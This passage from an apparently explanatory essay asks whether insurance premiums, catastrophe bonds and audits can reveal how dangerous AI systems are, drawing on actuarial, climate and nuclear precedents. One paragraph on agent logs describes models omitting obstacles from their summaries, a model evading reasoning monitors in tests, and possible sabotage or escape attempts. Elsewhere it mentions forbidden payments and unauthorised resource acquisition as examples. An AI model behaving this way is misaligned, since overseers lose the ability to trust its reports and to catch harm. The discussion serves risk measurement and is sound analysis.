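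A change in the scale parameter, β, has a large effect far out in the tail. In McNeil's curve for Danish fires, about one in 1,350 of the losses above 10 million kroner would exceed 500 million. If β doubled, about one in 350 would. But if the 109 losses used to fit the curve were spread evenly over 11 years, we could estimate the yearly growth in β only to within about eight percentage points either way, so a trend that doubled β in nine years could easily go undetected.

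Jones and colleagues do not account for change over time in their forecasts of rare model behaviour. Unlike fire insurers, AI evaluators can run another 1,000 queries on each new version and fit a new line, instead of guessing how the old line has moved. Keeping the queries current is harder, because they depend on what people will ask next.

Climate change is the closest precedent insurers have for estimating a risk that keeps changing. Nguyen and Orfanos (2026), in *Forecasting What Has Never Happened*, an essay published by the Society of Actuaries, point out that credibility formulas assume the future will resemble a weighted average of the past, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the climate warms. Catastrophe models can do better because modellers can use physics to simulate storms that have never happened, as Clark did. They can then estimate the 1-in-100-year loss under 1.5°C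 or 2°C of warming.

Models that learn only from past data have trouble predicting events more extreme than any in that data. In one experiment, researchers removed every Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and the model then failed to forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed these storms only from the Atlantic, the model recovered much of its ability there because it had learned from similar storms in the Pacific. AI evaluation is mostly in the same position. A failure seen in one model or industry can alert testers to the same failure in another, but past results give little basis for predicting a failure worse than any seen so far.

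Modellers can also use physics to predict how the risk will drift. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, which gives them a starting point for estimating how much heavier rain will become. They are less sure how the number of hurricanes will change. No comparable law relates an AI model's size or training to the harm it will do.

AI capabilities also change much faster than the climate. The planet has recently been warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so the climate barely changes during a one-year policy. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would grow tenfold in that year.

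### Shorter policies, new tests and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to sell shorter policies. If some risk did grow in step with time horizons, it would rise by about 80% during a three-month policy and 20% during a one-month one. Short terms let the insurer change its price before an error grows large, but the customer may lose cover just when a new version proves dangerous. Shorter terms also don't solve the problem of late claims, and an update can change the insured risk partway through even a one-month policy unless the contract names the version it covers.

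Retesting at every update addresses that more directly, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require regular evaluations. Retesting is practical for a developer that releases a model every few months, since METR takes one to two weeks to do about 1,000 runs. But a test of that size will miss many changes that matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, evaluators need about 2,300 runs of each version. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, they need about 23,500.

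Monitoring can detect some changes in risk between tests. Many car insurers offer telematics, which uses a device or phone app to record mileage, speed and hard braking. Hard braking is useful because it is much more common than crashing. Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance from agents' logs, which contain similar warnings. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 100 runs, a control blocks nearly all such attempts, and only one run in 10,000 causes a loss. If both rates doubled, the next 10,000 runs would show about 200 blocked attempts instead of 100, a clear increase, while losses would rise from about one to two, which could easily be chance. The insurer would still have to check that blocked attempts and losses rise together.

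The logs must record what the agent did, not only what it reported. If an update makes a model more likely to leave obstacles out of its summaries, a monitor that relies on those summaries could show fewer problems even though the update made things worse. Reading the model's written reasoning would not fully solve this, because GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

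Evaluators could also make each result expire at a new model version, a new tool or permission, or a stated growth in use, whichever came first. A calendar date would be a backstop for changes that nobody reported, but it would be too crude on its own, since an agent might gain access to a bank account the day after its test. Expiry wouldn't mean that the system had become dangerous, only that the old record counted for less. The evaluator would reset n in the credibility formula to zero, or to whatever fraction of the old record they could justify, and the estimate would move back towards the class rate until someone ran the test again.

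An expired result should stay on file, and the developer should keep the model that was tested. If a claim arrives two years after a version was withdrawn, investigators will need a copy that still runs, with the instructions and tools it had at the time, to find out how often that version failed.

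## Can insurance prices reveal how dangerous an AI system is?

An insurer that may have to pay for an AI failure has good reason to estimate how likely it is before selling the policy. It loses money if it charges too little, and a competitor with better information can take the customer if it charges too much. An AI tester who underestimates a failure rate may lose some reputation but normally doesn't have to pay for the damage. Insurers can also ask for records that customers would never publish. A premium could therefore combine a lot of private information into one number that the insurer has staked money on.

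Trout and colleagues hope that insurers' financial stake will improve AI auditing as a whole. Lead author Cristian Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for AI agents, so they have a stake too. Trout also wrote several of the proposals discussed below.

### What a premium contains

The core of a premium is the expected payment, which can be much smaller than the expected harm. If a policy has a deductible d and a limit m, then for a loss L the insurer pays

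payment = min(max(L − d, 0), m)

Ranking AI systems by insurance premium can put them in the wrong order of danger, because the insurer pays for losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a policy has no deductible and a limit of $15 million, the cap on an AI product from Mosaic and Munich Re. System A has a 2% chance a year of causing a $15 million loss, and system B has a 1% chance of causing a $15 billion loss. The insurer's expected payment is $300,000 a year for A and $150,000 for B, so A's owner would pay about twice the premium, even though B's expected harm is $150 million a year, 500 times A's.

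Prices for higher layers of cover would reveal more about the risk of large losses. If a policy that pays only the part of a loss between $100 million and $101 million costs $5,000 before loadings, the insurer thinks there is about a 0.5% chance of a loss that large. A full set of such prices would give an exceedance curve, but only up to the highest layer insurers sell. According to Trout and colleagues, AI policies currently stop at $50 million.

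Liability insurance also covers what a customer legally owes rather than the harm itself. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, even though this prevents no accidents. Harm spread thinly over millions of people may never lead to a claim.

The rest of the premium is loading. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, so an outsider can estimate the expected payment fairly well in an established line of business, but has little basis for doing so for a new kind of catastrophe. Insurers told Trout that they might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. If the premium is 8% and any claim would use up the whole limit, the insurer thinks the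 chance of a claim is 4% a year if half the premium is expected payment, but 0.8% if only a tenth is.

Prices can also change much faster than the risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The price rose more than the danger did because insurers had little capital left and did not know what to charge.

Even an insurer whose prices are right on average may not know which customers are dangerous. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Trout takes this as evidence that they price cyber risk well overall, but acknowledges that it is little evidence of whether they price each customer accurately. An insurer could charge 100 AI companies the same premium and make a steady profit, but its prices would not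 help an evaluator compare the companies.

Differences between premiums from the same insurer are more informative, because some of the loading cancels out. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. These price differences probably understate the differences in risk. If two customers have expected claims of $100,000 and $50,000, and each policy also costs $50,000 to run, the premiums are $150,000 and $100,000, so the safer customer gets a 33% discount for having half the risk.

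### What insurers sell in late 2026

Most AI risk still has no separate price. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are starting to exclude AI risk from these policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an optional exclusion introduced in January by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies. It excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include any trained system that can create text, images or code. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms.

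John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes him as saying there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping it broad, but the problem is real. If an engineer uses a chatbot while designing a ladder and the ladder breaks and injures someone, lawyers could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

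Exclusions could eventually make prices more informative. An executive at Munich Re expects companies to buy back the cover they have lost, and the extra charge would price their AI risk separately. But Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. The price would then leave out the shared failures that are hardest to estimate.

Some insurers already sell AI cover for problems such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement, as an addition to a cyber policy or as a separate policy. Others guarantee a model's performance. Suppose a guarantee pays $50 for every error above 2% on 100,000 documents, and the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the error rate will be 3%. A 3% rate would mean 1,000 extra errors and a payment of $50,000, so the expected payment is $5,000. A premium based on that estimate is close to an evaluation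 result, because the insured event is a measured failure rate. However, the guarantee covers only the kinds of error that both sides thought to include in the contract.

Why don't insurers offer more? *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurers' organisation the Geneva Association, assessed generative AI against Baruch Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk, proposed in 1982.

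| Berliner's criterion | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Actuarial: losses happen at random | Hard to establish without systematic validation |
| Actuarial: the largest possible loss is manageable | Faulty code or a long-lasting failure could cause very large losses |
| Actuarial: the average loss is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation could be expensive |
| Actuarial: losses are frequent enough to estimate | Too few data now, probably enough in the medium term |
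| Actuarial: the insurer knows enough about the customer | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how customers manage them |
| Market: premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, which hurts small firms most |
| Market: limits are acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Society: cover is consistent with public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
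| Society: cover is legally permissible | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

They call the ratings subjective, and the problems they rate most serious are all actuarial. This makes it hard to learn about danger from prices, because the actuarial criteria cover what an evaluator wants to know: how often losses happen, how large they are and whether anyone can verify them. Where insurers lack that information, they will either refuse to sell coverage or charge mostly for their own uncertainty.

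In a survey of 600 businesses in six countries, Jia and colleagues found that more than 90% saw a need for AI insurance, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Demand was higher among firms that used generative AI often or had already had a severe failure. Because of this adverse selection, premiums would reflect the risk of those firms rather than of AI users in general.

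### Audits, claims records and invented disasters

Insurers can be useful to evaluators even when their prices aren't, because they can refuse to cover a company that won't allow testing. This gives them access that outside researchers rarely get.

In 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires, US property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to set standards and test equipment. The closest equivalents for AI differ widely in what they require. ISO 42001, an international management standard published in 2023, requires organisations to define how they will check a system but doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC-1, the standard from Trout's employer, AIUC, prescribes safeguards against hallucinations, and a system must pass third-party tests to be certified. These tests, and AIUC's quarterly revisions, make it the most useful existing standard for measurement, though also the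 most burdensome. AIUC benefits if insurers adopt it. A certificate shows only that a system passed, so evaluators should want the test data as well.

Insurers also have reason to pay for tests that developers might skip. Trout and colleagues recommend "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately break part of a system. For example, they might corrupt one agent's output to see whether the other agents detect the problem or pass it on, which an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show.

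Claims records could provide the dollar amounts that public incident databases lack. There is a good precedent in medicine, where the Closed Claims Project used insurers' malpractice records to develop safer practices for anaesthetists, and premiums fell. For a large AI claim, investigators could also rerun the same prompts on the underlying model without the customer's software, to find out whether the model or the software caused the failure. The claim file would then show evaluators both the cause and the cost of a real failure.

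They might never see the file, though. Trout and colleagues warn that a company facing a lawsuit may prefer to conceal its findings, since they could be evidence of negligence, and may see hiring a lawyer as a better investment than hiring a safety engineer. Insurers may also keep claims data to themselves as a commercial advantage. Even when they share it, it can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards.

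Governments can ask insurers for estimates without waiting for a market to develop. Under its terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury invents an attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. The 2026 exercise combines a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyber attack that takes down a cloud provider for up to a week. Most insurers with terrorism business have to take part, and running the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose the same kind of exercise for AI.

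This is cheap and reaches far more of the market than a voluntary exercise. It also gives people practice in thinking about events that haven't happened. But like the Lloyd's disaster scenarios, it would give only the cost of an event, mainly the insured part, and not its probability.

### Losses too large to pay

A company that can't pay for the damage it might cause has too little financial reason to prevent it. Suppose an AI developer has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and would be bankrupt after paying $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected cost is only $50 million. Now suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

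Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect more than the company has. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer has more money than the developer and charges for the risk in advance. But the insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. With a limit of $2 billion, it would expect to pay only $2 million a year for this catastrophe, so halving the risk would save it $1 million a year.

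Governments can pay far more than any insurer, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that they too would be unable to pay after an existential catastrophe. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. An insurer could therefore sell extinction cover for almost nothing without losing money on it, and no sensible customer would pay more. The price would be about zero whether the probability of extinction was one in ten or one in a billion.

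Prices for smaller disasters might still be relevant if those disasters share causes with extinction. A developer that pays less for insurance because it controls its agents well may also be less likely to lose control of a much more capable system. This is plausible, but the premium wouldn't show how strong the connection is.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the value of preventing a catastrophe can be infinite even though nobody can lose more than everything they own. The infinity in his theorem comes from how much people value their last few dollars, whereas the infinite mean losses in cyber insurance come from dollar losses with no upper limit.

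Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let y = ln C. A standard assumption in economics is that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, in proportion to

C^(−η) = e^(−ηy)

where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a person whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level values an extra dollar 100 times as much. If y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of an extra future dollar is finite:

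E[e^(−ηy)] = exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2)

But σ has to be estimated from limited data. Accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, whose tails thin out much more slowly.

If each further tenfold fall in consumption were 1,000 times less likely than the last, the expected value of an extra dollar would be finite. The dollar becomes 100 times as valuable with each fall, so each step would add only a tenth as much to the expected value as the one before. Far out in a Student t distribution, however, each tenfold fall is nearly as likely as the last. Each step then adds more than the one before, and the expected value is infinite. In theory, people would give up any amount today to secure one extra dollar in the future. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

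William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs both a sufficiently heavy tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either assumption fails, the result can be finite. He also pointed out that the second assumption has the implausible implication that people would give up almost everything to remove even a minute chance of an asteroid destroying humanity.

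Nordhaus's reply is a convincing argument against infinite spending. But keeping the amount finite requires assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and the amount then depends on that floor. With η at 2, lowering the floor from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% makes an extra dollar in the worst case 100 times as valuable. Weitzman himself recognised this dependence. Anyone who publishes an expected harm for AI catastrophes should therefore state the worst case they assumed, because that choice may affect the estimate more than any test result.

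### How nuclear insurers set prices with almost no losses

Nuclear power is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. In the 1950s, US electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and no insurer would cover the risk alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, concentrated legal responsibility and committed the government to covering losses above a certain amount. Insurers then pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

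The pool had hardly any claims to analyse, so it relied on engineering. It employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each site and calculate a rating that can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout (2025) reports that these ratings correlate with reports from the government's safety regulator and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

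In a 1981 study, researchers used nuclear insurance premiums to work out that insurers expected one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. The insurers had not published this estimate, which proved more accurate than the government's. People hope to use insurance prices in the same way to estimate the danger of AI systems.

The answer calls for caution because it depends on how much of the premium the researchers treated as loading, and a cautious insurer's price can look like foresight when the risk turns out to be high. The study also appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, which may already have raised premiums.

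The insurers also priced only the bottom layer of the risk. They now cover roughly the first $500 million of a disaster, reactor owners collectively cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. After inflation, the insurers' pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957. The government's own fees were much cruder than the insurers' premiums. It charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so careful and careless operators with plants of the same size paid the same.

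Insurers have been much worse at pricing risks they hadn't thought about. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and some wrongly believed their policies excluded pandemics. Trout concludes that insurers handle uncertain risks well once they have recognised them.

AI developers could give insurers the right to inspect their systems, as nuclear operators do. But there is no obvious substitute for the decades that engineers have spent studying reactors, whose designs change slowly. An inspector who had learned how one AI model fails might have to start again a few months later, when a new model replaces it.

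### Fees, bonds and compulsory cover for AI catastrophes

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a nuclear-style system for AI. Only the developers of the most advanced models would be legally responsible for a catastrophe, up to a fixed amount and whether or not they were negligent. They would have to carry insurance, and insurers would estimate the risk through their own modeling and monitoring. The rules would also apply to near misses, which is sensible because near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

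For risks too large for insurers, his other 2024 paper has the government promise to pay and charge developers a fee for each large training run. Officials would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts would supply the probability. To reward honest answers, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Part of the score is

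ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the experts had predicted that only 15% would say so. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70%, whose answer was less common than predicted, score about −0.19. This scoring assumes that experts who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so they score best by reporting it honestly if they expect others to be honest too.

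The method rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so it can't correct a mistake they all share. Developers would also want to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, making sure most of the experts are independent, and fining anyone who colludes. The fee could influence developers' behaviour even when the risk is extinction, because they would pay it before any harm occurs. But it would be a tax based on expert opinion rather than a market price.

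Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors. A developer pays them yearly interest, called a coupon, while their money sits in a separate fund. If a defined catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates the coupon as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

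Five developers each paying $10 million a year would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

This calculation assumes a 2% probability and derives a price, but an evaluator would need to derive the probability from the price. With a coupon of 12%, the expected loss is 4% if investors demand an extra return of twice the expected loss, and 2% if they demand five times the expected loss. Both multiples are within the historical range for catastrophe bonds. The multiple for AI bonds could be above that range, because a disaster large enough to trigger them would probably also cause AI shares to crash. Investors demand a higher return on an asset that loses money when their other investments do, and an outsider could mistake that extra return for a higher probability of disaster.

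It is also hard to choose what should trigger the bond's payout. A court's award of damages accurately measures harm but can take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring resources above some threshold without permission, allows quick payment, but the payment may not match the harm. The bond could instead pay when industry-wide losses pass a set amount, but then a careful developer shares the cost of a careless one's failure.

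A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let each developer define its own trigger and rely on investors to demand a higher return if the definition is weak. This avoids having to agree on a list of AI disasters in advance. But if one developer's bond pays 9% and another's pays 12%, an evaluator can't tell whether the systems differ or only the triggers. Investors' attitudes to risk matter as well. In a simple version of the model behind the proposal, investors compare the bond with a safe return r:

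(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here p is the chance of losing everything, R is the amount the bond repays per dollar if nothing goes wrong, and a measures investors' dislike of risk. With p at 2% and a safe interest rate of 4%, the bond must pay about 8% if a is 1 and about 23% if a is 3, although the danger is the same in both cases.

These markets would also be thin. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and say that investors would know much less about the risk than developers. A price set by a few specialist funds that rarely trade would mostly reflect those funds' opinions. AI Frontiers suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it could mean the risk is higher than developers assumed. It might also mean that investors distrusted the trigger or didn't understand the product.

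Trout (2025) argues for a narrow mandate requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it wouldn't assess the risk independently. Trout thinks a broader mandate with limits of around $100 million would do little good, because insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims data instead of studying the risk in advance.

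Cover of $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million a year if priced at 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects insurers to offer no more than about $500 million. Beyond that, developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would force insurers to create a joint pool. The mutual or pool would probably be the only seller.

A single specialist insurer could afford to employ good engineers and demand access to models, much as the nuclear pool does. But because it would have no competitors, nobody could profit by spotting errors in its prices. If it were a mutual, the companies whose risk it measured would own it and supply much of its expertise.

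Trout also accepts that insurers would find it hard to price the risk of each company's technology, and might have to rely on cruder facts such as the company's size and the industries that use its products. He argues that such premiums would still discourage developers from expanding too fast. They may well do that, but a premium based on a developer's size wouldn't show whether its latest model was more dangerous than the one before.
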